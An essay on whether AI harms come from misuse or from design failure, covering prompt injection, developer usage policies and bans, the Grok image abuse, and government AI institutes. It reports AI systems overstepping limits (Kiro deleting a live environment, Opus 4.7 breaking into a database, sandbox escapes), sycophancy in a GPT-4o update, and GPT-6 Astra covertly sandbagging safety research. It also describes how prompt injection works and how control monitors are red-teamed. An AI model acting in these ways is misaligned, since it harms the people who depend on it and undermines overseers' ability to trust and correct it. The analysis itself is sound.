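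CISA started its Secure by Design programme in April 2023 to shift the burden of security from customers to manufacturers. In May 2024 it added a pledge with seven security goals, and the number of companies that signed grew from 68 to more than 250. Signatories promise to work towards these goals in good faith for one year and should publish any measurable progress. But the *Secure by Design Pledge* is "voluntary and not legally binding", so it gives customers no legal claim if a defect in a signatory's product harms them.

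The programme has since lost much of its influence. Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who led it, resigned in April 2025, and Cybersecurity Dive described its future as in doubt. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA officials who led Secure by Design initiative resign* (2025) reports that they left as CISA was cutting back more widely, dropping one tool for hunting intruders and preparing to retire another. The programme continued for a time after they left. In June 2025 its manager, Kirk Lawrence, compared its principles to locking the front door, meaning that they are a first step and a burglar may still get in, according to Washington Technology's *Secure by Design is just the start, CISA official says* (2025).

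CrowdStrike's own data give Easterly some support. In 2025, 67% of the software flaws that Chinese groups exploited gave them immediate access to the system. Better engineering would have removed some of these product flaws.

Her argument does not cover every intrusion. In 2025, 82% of CrowdStrike's detections involved no malware, and many intruders logged in with valid accounts. The gang that CrowdStrike calls Scattered Spider got into cloud accounts almost entirely by persuading help-desk staff to reset passwords. Flawless code would not have prevented those break-ins, but a login system that a stranger can't reset by phone might have. That would still be a design fix, though a broader one than fixing the bugs on MITRE's list.

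### Deceptive text as attack or design weakness

This argument also arises with AI agents, which can treat hidden text in an email as an instruction, as the wholesaler's agent might have done. Security specialists call planting such text "prompt injection."

CrowdStrike attributes AI harm to attackers. According to its report, the risk comes from people who abuse the way AI systems process instructions, "not from the AI acting maliciously on its own". That is true, but it leaves out a third possibility, that the agent meant no harm and was still badly designed. In its press release, CrowdStrike more bluntly calls prompts "the New Malware". If a prompt is malware, the natural remedy is something like antivirus software, and the report's catalogue includes a product that watches the traffic between people, agents and models for malicious prompts.

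(The press release also has attackers injecting prompts at more than 90 organisations. That number seems to come from a single episode in August 2025, when malicious code already on the victims' machines put their own AI coding tools to work looking for passwords. This is closer to a burglar using the householder's ladder than to a trick played on a reader.)

Someone who calls the same event a design weakness looks at what the agent is allowed to do after it has been fooled. The fixes are narrower permissions, a firmer separation between the owner's instructions and everything else the agent reads, and a person's approval before any step that is costly or hard to undo.

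Suppose, using invented numbers, that the furniture wholesaler's agent receives 100 emails like the false invoice in a year and a filter stops 98 of them. The two that get through cost $48,000 each, or $96,000 in total. Now suppose instead that the agent can't change a supplier's bank details until somebody has phoned the supplier on a known number. All 100 emails may fool the agent, but almost none will lead to a payment, because the check works even when the model is wrong. If the wholesaler has 60 genuine changes a year and each call takes ten minutes, the calls take ten hours of staff time. A cheap filter is still worth having if it saves even one payment, but its benefit depends on how often it is right.

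The wholesaler pays for a filter every year in addition to the agent, whereas the vendor can add a confirmation step once for all its customers.

A developer could fairly object to the word "defect". If nobody can build a language model that always ignores planted instructions, the model is no worse than the state of the art, and the person who planted the text is still a criminal. This is a decent defence of the model but a weaker one of the product around it. A vendor who knows that the model can be fooled can plan for it, just as carmakers fit crumple zones because they can't prevent every collision.

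Sophos recommends detection at scale against criminals who use AI, but for attacks on AI systems it puts policy and secure design first. CrowdStrike also tells customers to control what AI tools can reach and to demand secure settings from suppliers. So the security companies know about design fixes, although they have less to sell there than in detection.

### What the vendors can say in reply

Security vendors answer, with good reason, that the attackers are real and the customer has to do something today. CrowdStrike's staff noticed the intruder at the law firm before the theft was complete, and a campaign for better software would not have helped the firm that afternoon.

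Sophos reports that in June 2026 CISA cut the time it allows for patching the most dangerous flaws to three days, and cited AI as one reason attackers now exploit flaws sooner. Attackers used a flaw in a product from the software company Ivanti within 24 hours of the publication of a working demonstration, so a customer who met the new deadline could still have patched two days too late. During those two days, monitoring may be the only protection a customer has.

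Customers also can't repair other people's software. The furniture wholesaler has no access to the agent's code and little leverage over the technology vendor, but it can buy an email filter and have it running by the evening.

The reply justifies the purchase better than the diagnosis. Fast exploitation is a reason to monitor networks, but it is equally a reason to ship fewer flaws, because each one now leaves customers less time to react. A company can sell monitoring to one customer at a time, whereas reducing flaws requires a manufacturer to spend money preventing losses that fall mostly on others. Easterly tried to address this by giving buyers a list of questions for their suppliers, hoping that enough buyers would ask them. A large bank can refuse to buy until it gets good answers. The wholesaler can ask the same questions, but it would find it harder to wait because its two biggest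 competitors have already bought the agent.

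## How AI developers describe and handle misuse

A security company can spot an attacker who uses an AI model, but the model's developer can also refuse the attacker's requests and close the account. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the American companies behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, handle misuse in similar ways. They forbid certain uses, look for people who break the rules, ban them, and publish reports on the most striking cases.

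### What the rules forbid

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* applies to everyone who submits input to the company's models, and Anthropic calls all of them "users". A business that builds a product on Claude is a user, and so are its customers. If the wholesaler's payment agent ran on Claude, the vendor that designed it and the wholesaler that bought it would both be users.

Most of the prohibitions concern obvious harm, such as malware, biological weapons, fraud and the sexual abuse of children. Some protect Anthropic's business, including bans on reselling access and on training other models with Claude's answers. A few are closer to house rules, such as those against erotic chats, prolonged and needless cruelty to the models, and handing in AI-assisted work without permission. The last of these covers the homework that Hoffmann left out of her category of misuse. Breaking any of these rules is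 misuse of Claude in the broad sense, though sometimes nobody else is worse off. Anthropic can agree different restrictions with government customers, so an act that is misuse under one contract may be acceptable under another.

High-risk uses, such as medical advice and loan decisions, carry extra requirements. A qualified person must review the model's recommendation before anyone relies on it, and that person "remains responsible for the accuracy and appropriateness" of the result. This check is sensible because models make mistakes, but it also means that a model's error is treated as the reviewer's failure. Reviewers can miss these errors, as staff did when they confirmed false matches in the British visa test.

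The rule for machinery that could hurt someone is better designed. The equipment, or a controller that doesn't depend on the model's output, has to enforce limits on things like speed, force and dose. Those limits hold even when the model is wrong and the supervisor isn't watching. Anthropic evidently expects such failures, but the customer has to build and pay for the protection.

### From detection to a ban

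Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page divides the handling of misuse into six steps: detect, investigate, attribute, disrupt, strengthen and share. "Disrupt" means banning the accounts. "Strengthen" means using the findings to improve filters, policies and product safeguards, so a misuse case can lead to product changes as well as a ban.

Misuse can also lead to changes in the rules. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and news sites. Several scattered rules already prohibited this, and Anthropic gathered them into one section on deceptive campaigns, which has been in force since 12 November.

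Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and 1.45 million in the second half (Anthropic, 2026). In the first half of 2026 it banned 11.4 million, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year, according to the latest edition of its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

The figure includes people who broke the commercial terms or used Claude from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it, so it doesn't show that misuse rose eightfold. One operation can also open many accounts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports that OpenAI traced more than 15,000 accounts to a single campaign to "distil" ChatGPT, or copy its abilities by collecting its answers. If a campaign of that size replaced every account weekly, it would produce 390,000 bans in six months.

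Some of the people Anthropic bans have done nothing wrong. The company received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11%. A year earlier it had reversed 1,000 out of 35,000, about 3%. Only a few percent of banned users appeal, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of those who didn't had a good case.

Investigators understand only a small share of misuse cases well. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to assess properly. It found attackers using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. This is useful evidence about how criminals work, but it covers a tiny fraction of the cases in the headline total.

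### What the threat reports describe

Developers publish the most notable cases in threat reports. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, which Anthropic says are not typical misuse. In one operation, a group that public reporting links to the Russian hackers known as Midnight Blizzard targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It stole mailboxes from makers of drone components and took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to reach guests. When a security product detected its malware, AI agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer detected it.

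A news report carried by the American broadcaster WDBO described the cases in this document as the work of "bad actors". That is accurate for the Russian group, which was engaged in espionage. But Claude did some of the rewriting, so its safeguards had also fallen short, and Anthropic says it strengthened them after each case.

Anthropic found no misuse of its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, apart from one case of distillation, and it points to their safeguards as a reason. This is mildly encouraging, but Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says trusted access to Mythos began around April, so outsiders had it for only part of the period the report covers. The report would also leave out any misuse that nobody detected.

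OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) similarly contains case studies of romance scams and covert influence operations, with names such as "Date Bait" and "Fish Food". In the accompanying post, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026), OpenAI observes that the people behind them usually combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and sometimes use several companies' models. A ban therefore removes only one of their tools.

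An October case shows the limits of closing accounts. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes a fake research centre that Russian operatives ran in Latin America with help from ChatGPT. But local employees, who apparently didn't know whom they were working for, wrote much of what it published. OpenAI could close the operatives' accounts but had no power over the centre.

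Google says it defends Gemini with classifiers (programs that pick out forbidden requests), protections inside the model and by disabling accounts. In May 2026 it also announced the first case in which it believed an attacker had used AI to develop a "zero-day" exploit, which uses a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Google thinks it may have prevented a mass attack by finding the exploit first. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) gives a fuller account, based on Gemini data and investigations by Mandiant, Google's security business. Google published it on a page where readers can request a demonstration, so it is partly in the same position as CrowdStrike and Sophos, with good evidence but also something to sell.

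A developer can ban only people who have accounts. Anthropic reports that criminals connected with the extortion group ShinyHunters stole an API key (a password that lets software use a model) from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack others through the victim's account. The fraudster who emailed the wholesaler's agent did not have an account at all. Anthropic's policy forbids prompt injection, but that does little to stop someone who isn't a customer.

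### What developers test before release

Usage policies cover what people do with a model, while safety frameworks are meant to address what a model could do before anyone has done it. Anthropic published the first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework. All three cover more than misuse.

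| Framework | Dangers from users | Dangers from the model or its use in AI research | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 version | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks | AI that speeds up AI research | Protection against malicious users before release; strong security for the model's files |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation | Models that could evade human control, automated AI research | A documented case that the safeguards are adequate; security against theft; monitoring of the model's reasoning |
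| Anthropic, 2026 version | Chemical and biological weapons | Sabotage by the model, automated AI research | Filters and security; written assessments of the remaining risk |

Anthropic's row leaves out cyberattacks because the company handles them separately. A system card is the report on testing that a developer publishes with a release. The card for Anthropic's newest models, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviews in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, covers cyber in a separate chapter from the one on the Responsible Scaling Policy.

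Safeguards against users are more concrete than safeguards against the model itself. A filter is meant to block certain questions about viruses, and a company can pay people to try to get past it. If the risk is that a model might sabotage its owner's work, there is no outsider to block. Developers can train the model differently, monitor it and limit its access, but somebody still has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Mowshowitz heads one section "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2", which suggests how contested those judgements are.

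Some defences also work against both misuse and misbehaviour. Securing a model's files protects them from thieves and would make it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Limiting which databases an agent can open helps whether a criminal has tricked the agent or the agent has made a mistake on its own.

### One model with and without safeguards

In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards "to guard against misuse", which allow the company to offer it to everyone. Mythos is for organisations that have applied and passed a check.

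Fable's classifiers screen for requests such as writing an exploit or doing most kinds of biology research. When they flag one, an older model answers instead in most Claude applications, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page. Opus 4.8 handles cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 handles biology. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up this fallback themselves. Anthropic also keeps Fable users' data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse.

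These filters block many honest users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% in August to reduce false alarms, while still barring work in virology and toxicology. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 then blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

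The drop in blocks can't confirm that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old filter stopped 1,000 requests, 50 of them from criminals, and a new filter stops 450. The new filter might still stop all 50 criminal requests along with 400 honest ones, down from 950, or it might stop only 30 criminal requests and 420 honest ones. Blocks fall by 55% in both cases, so an outsider would need to know how many harmful requests got through.

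Honest users who still trigger the filters can ask for an exemption. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes the cybersecurity exemption, which has three tiers.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
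| Red Team | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

An individual applicant must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. For the Red Team tier, an organisation must confirm that it does background checks, controls its staff's devices and restricts outgoing network traffic. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation must be at least a year old and employ two testers with offensive security certificates. Anthropic reviews every application for the Specialized tier together with the US government, so that government has a say in who may use Claude to test a power grid.

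Preventing misuse places part of the burden on people who were never going to misuse anything. They fill in forms, reorganise their security and usually let Anthropic keep their data. The inconvenience may be brief. A researcher writing for AppSec Santa (2026) was blocked in the morning and approved by the afternoon. The same article reports that in April OpenAI restricted a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders.

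There are good reasons to accept these burdens. Anthropic points out that finding a flaw to fix it takes the same skill an attacker needs. A check on identity and purpose supplies information about intention that, as Hoffmann noted, a model can't see in a request. Some of the security demands would also have helped in real cases. If the key that the ShinyHunters criminals stole had been subject to the program's seven-day limit, it would have stopped working two weeks earlier.

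Attackers who can't access the best model can still use others. Every cyber operation in Anthropic's September report used the company's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which are weaker and more widely available.

Fable and Mythos are the same model and differ almost entirely in their safeguards against misuse by people. If the model tends to misread instructions or delete the wrong folder, both versions will have that tendency. Anthropic has to fix it by changing the model itself, because stricter identity checks won't remove it. Anthropic has made some changes of this kind. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the new version was less inclined to break out of sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models. Every customer gets that improvement without having to apply for it.

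### Grok and the people who prompted it

At the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking the chatbot Grok to undress people in photographs that others had posted, and it often did. xAI, which developed Grok, owned X at the time. Most of the people in the pictures were women, and some were children. Booth's hourly estimate refers to these images.

X responded in the first days of January by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted much the same thing. He later said that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, and that hostile manipulation of prompts might sometimes make it do something unexpected.

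Soon afterwards, around 9 January, X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers. This made users easier to identify but left the feature working for anyone who paid. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok on the network from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, including for subscribers. It also promised to block the generation of such images where they are illegal. Reuters reporters who tested Grok after these changes still obtained sexualised pictures, sometimes after telling the chatbot that the person had not consented.

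X was right that the users had done wrong. They typed the requests, and many knew that the person in the photograph would object. But misuse is use against the developer's intentions, and in a large number of cases users simply asked a public chatbot for a picture in plain words and got one. The manipulated prompts Musk described account for at most some of the requests.

The January restrictions are also evidence against the strong version of the misuse account, in which no reasonable change to the system would have made a difference. X announced them within about two weeks of blaming users. The Reuters tests showed that they were imperfect, and a determined person could have used another image generator. But a refusal by Grok still makes the abuse less convenient and keeps it off the network where the victim's friends and colleagues would see it.

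### The outage that Amazon called user error

The second dispute concerns a mistake rather than a crime. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. The newspaper's sources inside Amazon said that engineers had let Kiro change a system, and that the agent had decided to delete the environment and build it again.

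Amazon disputed this account in a public statement. It attributed the interruption to user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and denied that AI was the cause. The engineer had broader permissions than expected, and Amazon argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions.

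Much of Amazon's defence is reasonable. A junior employee with the same permissions could have deleted the same environment, and narrower permissions would have stopped both the employee and the agent. The event was also much smaller than people who remember CrowdStrike's faulty update would expect from the word "outage".

But the same incident can be both "user error" and "AI error". The permissions made it possible for Kiro to delete the environment, but they don't explain why it did so when a careful engineer would probably have looked for a less drastic repair or asked a colleague. To show that AI made no difference, Amazon would need evidence from more than one incident that people with the same access make this choice about as often.

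The user in this case was an Amazon engineer. Amazon had developed, deployed and used the agent, so the description didn't shift the cost of the outage to another company. It did protect the reputation of a product that Amazon sells to other companies, whose engineers also make mistakes with permissions.

Afterwards Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory review by a second person for access to live systems. A critic of the agent would have asked for much the same fix. Like the confirmation call to the timber supplier, the review limits the damage without anyone having to decide whether the person or the software was at fault. Customers who use Kiro elsewhere have to set up a similar review themselves.

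### Failures that developers report themselves

Developers sometimes say plainly that they were at fault. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI then published an explanation of what had gone wrong in training. The update had given new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thought this had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check, since people tend to like answers that agree with them. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the results of formal tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, so OpenAI released the update. None of the tests it used to decide whether to release a model measured flattery. It promised to add one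 that did and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to stop a launch.

No user had broken a rule in this incident, so a ban or an identity check would not have helped. The incident was also public, which made it hard to deny, and OpenAI lost fairly little by withdrawing the update. The company had more at stake in the Raine case, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, and was less forthcoming. It argued that the user had misused ChatGPT.

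In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had covertly done worse work on some safety research. This later admission is harder to explain by public pressure.

Anthropic has delayed models over concerns about both misuse and alignment (getting a model to do what its developers intend). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision. He also paused the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's misuse filters improve.

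That pause came three weeks after Anthropic described Fable 5.2's safeguards as robust. The two positions are compatible if the next models are more dangerous, since a filter that is good enough for one model can be too weak for a stronger one. Better filters would allow Anthropic to resume general releases, but they would not stop a model from misbehaving without a malicious user. The company has to use the six weeks to work on the model itself to address that problem.

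## How governments chose between misuse and failure

Governments also have to choose between misuse and failure when they decide what a public laboratory should test and what the law should require of developers. In Britain, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, seemed to choose misuse on 14 February 2025, when he renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name suggests protection against attackers, whereas "safety" normally covers accidents as well as crimes.

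### The renaming of the British institute

Rishi Sunak's government had set up the institute in 2023 to study advanced AI. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Sunak wanted it to explore everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

Kyle's list, in the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, was shorter. It included chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, all of which involve a person who means to do harm. The institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It also got a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) and study, among other things, how to stop abusers from making sexual images of children.

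Yet Kyle also said in the release that the institute's work "won't change". The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start. Hogarth's claim was only partly true, because the institute had invited grant applications on how AI might manipulate public opinion or reinforce bias in transport and emergency services (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*).

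Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London body that researches AI and society, objected that the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through its own institute and was now leaving them unaddressed. He cited scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and said it was unclear whether anyone else would take the work on.

Ten days later Kyle (2025) gave a partial answer in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that his department was dealing with bias through a competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning checks that firms adopt AI responsibly. So the government was still working on bias, but a competition for technical solutions is a weak substitute for a public laboratory with early access to the leading models and the staff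 to examine them.

The letter repeats the press release's list of crimes almost word for word. Citing an international scientific report led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, Kyle also told Onwurah that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious people, and that Britain must not ignore these risks. The release had left this out, so journalists who had only the release could reasonably miss it. Meyer wrote that the institute no longer seemed to be concentrating on the danger of AI "running amok".

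Other critics disliked the change for different reasons. The AI Now Institute (2025), an American research group, considered AI models too insecure for military use and worried about the closer partnership with the Ministry of Defence's laboratory. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, complained that the UK institute was still preoccupied with risk. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Bhatti argued for an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help people use the technology.

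### What the institute did afterwards

The institute's later work doesn't support Meyer's reading. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, it published RepliBench, which tests whether a model could copy itself to other computers without permission, a danger that can arise without a criminal.

It also set up separate teams for the two kinds of problem, as the AI Security Institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes. The Safeguards Analysis team works against misuse. It studies refusals, monitoring, vetted access and prompt injection, which the institute treats as an attack by a third party. The Control and Alignment teams work on loss of control, meaning that developers can no longer direct or stop a system.

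The division has a technical basis. A misuse safeguard usually assumes a well-behaved model and a badly behaved user. It may fail if the model itself tries to get round it, for example by hiding its actions from the monitor. The control team therefore assumes that the model might be working against its owner. They design precautions, such as a second model that flags suspicious actions for a person to check. A "red team" then builds a stand-in for a misaligned model and tries to defeat those precautions. The institute expects such precautions to stop working once models are so capable that people can no longer follow what they are auditing. Alignment research is meant for systems beyond that level.

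In July 2025 the AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund with over £15 million. Kyle backed it, saying it was crucial to make sure the technology "is behaving in our interests", according to Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025). His concern there was how AI itself behaves, rather than fraudsters and hackers. The fund drew more than 800 applications from 42 countries and gave grants to 60 projects, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. In one, Bengio's non-profit, LawZero, is trying to build a system with as little drive of its own as possible. In another, economists at Yale and MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI.

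By then the fund had grown to £27 million, of which OpenAI gave £5.6 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also belong to the coalition behind it. The firms whose models might fail are therefore paying for some of the research into preventing such failures, although the sums are small for companies of that size and the contributions are voluntary. According to its page on *The Alignment Project*, the AI Security Institute doesn't expect to run a similar programme in 2026 but plans other academic grants.

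Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes 2025 as the year Britain turned sharply away from AI safety and towards American priorities. This is partly true of British diplomacy, since Britain and the United States both refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit in the week of the institute's renaming, but it describes the work of the institute's researchers poorly.

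Birtwistle's objection has held up better. The renaming kept one kind of system failure, a powerful model that escapes control, and dropped another, a mediocre model that treats people unfairly, though the word "security" made only the second choice obvious. Loss of control could be far worse, but unfair treatment has already happened, and it tends to hurt the people with the least power to complain, such as the immigrants who lost visas after a voice-recognition error.

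### The American centre and its guidance

The United States had its own AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", and told the centre to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

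The "demonstrable" standard favoured misuse over failure in mid-2025, though the word sounds neutral. A tester can demonstrate that a model helps with a chemical weapon by asking it for help, but it is much harder to demonstrate that some future model would resist its developer. The standard has since become less one-sided because people have seen models misbehave. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, broke into a real company's database during a test.

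Lutnick also wanted the centre to look for "backdoors" and covert malicious behaviour in AI from adversary countries. A backdoor is a fault in the system, so his statement covers one kind of defect, but again one that a hostile person put there.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025) called the new name a sign of a deeper shift, from managing long-term risk to innovation and speed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the old institute's core mission continuing. In September 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Morales, 2026, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*). By October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White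 House* (2026), relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move to the White House.

Funding probably matters more than any of these names. The American centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Before the first renaming, the American institute had written the most detailed official treatment of misuse. It published a draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* in July 2024 and a revised draft in January 2025. The guidance is voluntary and covers only deliberate misuse, not a model's own mistakes, yet almost all its advice is for developers. Before training, they should work out how someone could abuse the planned model and decide how much risk they will accept. They should also protect the model's files from theft and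 test what the model can do. If the risk is still too high, they should not release it. After release, they should watch for abuse and publish what they learn.

A government can therefore attribute a danger to criminals and still give the developer most of the work of addressing it. This guidance gives the wholesaler's vendor no grounds for leaving fraud to the police. But the guidance is voluntary, and a developer who followed all of it could still release a model that deletes the wrong folder.

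The focus on misuse was limited to one document and the institute that wrote it. NIST as a whole took a wider view, and on the same day as that document's first draft it published a profile of twelve risks from generative AI, including false statements by models, harmful bias and people's tendency to trust machines too much.

### Foreseeable misuse in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires the provider of a high-risk system, meaning the firm that develops it and puts it on the market, to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse along with the risks of normal use. The Act defines such misuse as use that departs from the system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems.

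This closes a gap in usage policies. A provider still decides what its system is for, through its instructions and advertising, just as Anthropic decides what customers may do with Claude. But the provider remains responsible for a use its instructions ban if people will predictably ignore the ban. The definition also applies regardless of motive. It plainly covers a tired employee who approves everything the system suggests, and arguably covers some deliberate abuse, if the abuse is easy enough to predict.

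The Act requires the provider first to remove or reduce risks through design, as far as that is technically feasible, and then to add measures to control any that remain. The provider must also give the deployer information and, where appropriate, training. If these rules applied to the furniture wholesaler's payment agent, the vendor could not just write "always verify changes of bank details" in the manual. It would first have to consider whether the agent could be built so that it can't change bank details alone. The Act also requires designers to help human supervisors stay aware of automation bias, which is more than most vendors do when they tell customers to check the output.

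The rules would probably not apply to the wholesaler, though. Paying invoices isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring, policing, migration and critical infrastructure. The duties for high-risk uses were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them.

Large general-purpose models come under separate duties, and a code of practice from July 2025 explains how a developer can meet them. It names four risks that developers of the most capable models must always assess:

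- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The first three risks mostly require a malicious person, but loss of control doesn't, and the code lists possible causes such as deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to having its goals changed. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the underlying duties also bind companies that don't sign. By the summer of 2025, a few months after Kyle had published a list with only criminals on it, the EU had included both kinds of danger in the same document.

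### The case for regulating uses

Many people in the technology industry think this approach is a mistake. They want the law to punish harmful uses of AI and leave the development of models alone. The American venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has been the most persistent advocate of this view. It invests in AI companies that would have to pay to comply with development rules, but the argument still deserves an answer on its merits.

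The argument for regulating the use of AI rather than its development runs roughly as follows. A model is a general tool, and whether it does harm depends on what somebody does with it. Fraud, hacking and discrimination are already illegal, with or without AI. Legislators can fill gaps in the law, such as the one that existed for fake nude pictures. Rules on development impose costs on every developer for harms that may never happen. Large companies can hire lawyers to deal with such rules, but start-ups and volunteers who publish models for anyone to download can't.

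Senate Bill 1047, a 2024 California bill by state senator Scott Wiener, would have applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks that caused at least $500 million in damage. They also included similar damage by a model acting with little human oversight, if the same conduct by a person would be a crime. The bill therefore covered both misuse and failure, although most of the public debate concerned misuse.

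Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who opposed the bill, compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender or a guided bomb. He thought it would be odd to hold the motor's manufacturer responsible for the bomb. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September on related grounds. He objected that it selected models by size, regardless of whether anyone was using them in a risky setting, so a large model doing trivial work would face strict rules while a small, specialised and possibly more dangerous one would not.

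The comparison with motors fits only some models. A motor manufacturer doesn't know what its customers are building, whereas a developer that runs a model on its own computers receives every request and can make the model refuse, as X eventually did with Grok. Once a developer has published a model's files, it is in the manufacturer's position. The AI Security Institute accepts that monitoring and access controls are then largely impossible, and that users can train the refusals away. A strict duty to prevent misuse would therefore come close to a ban on publishing such models, which is the strongest point in Andreessen Horowitz's favour. But nobody can recall a published model, so developers can only deal with its dangers before release, and a rule requiring them to do so would be a rule on development.

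A ban on publication would also gain less time than its supporters might hope, unless other countries joined in. The AI Security Institute reports on its home page that the leading open models match the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

Punishing users also depends on catching them. If the police caught 2% (an invented figure) of people who send false invoices like the wholesaler's, a fine would have to exceed $2.4 million ($48,000 divided by 0.02) to make the crime unprofitable on average, and few fraudsters have that much. The legal economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that penalties after the event work badly when the culprit can't pay for the harm or is likely to escape, which makes safety rules set in advance more attractive. He also noted that regulators often know less about a risk than firms do, and that rules cost money even when nothing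 goes wrong. Both objections apply to AI, but a biological attack is a clear example of harm that no culprit could pay for.

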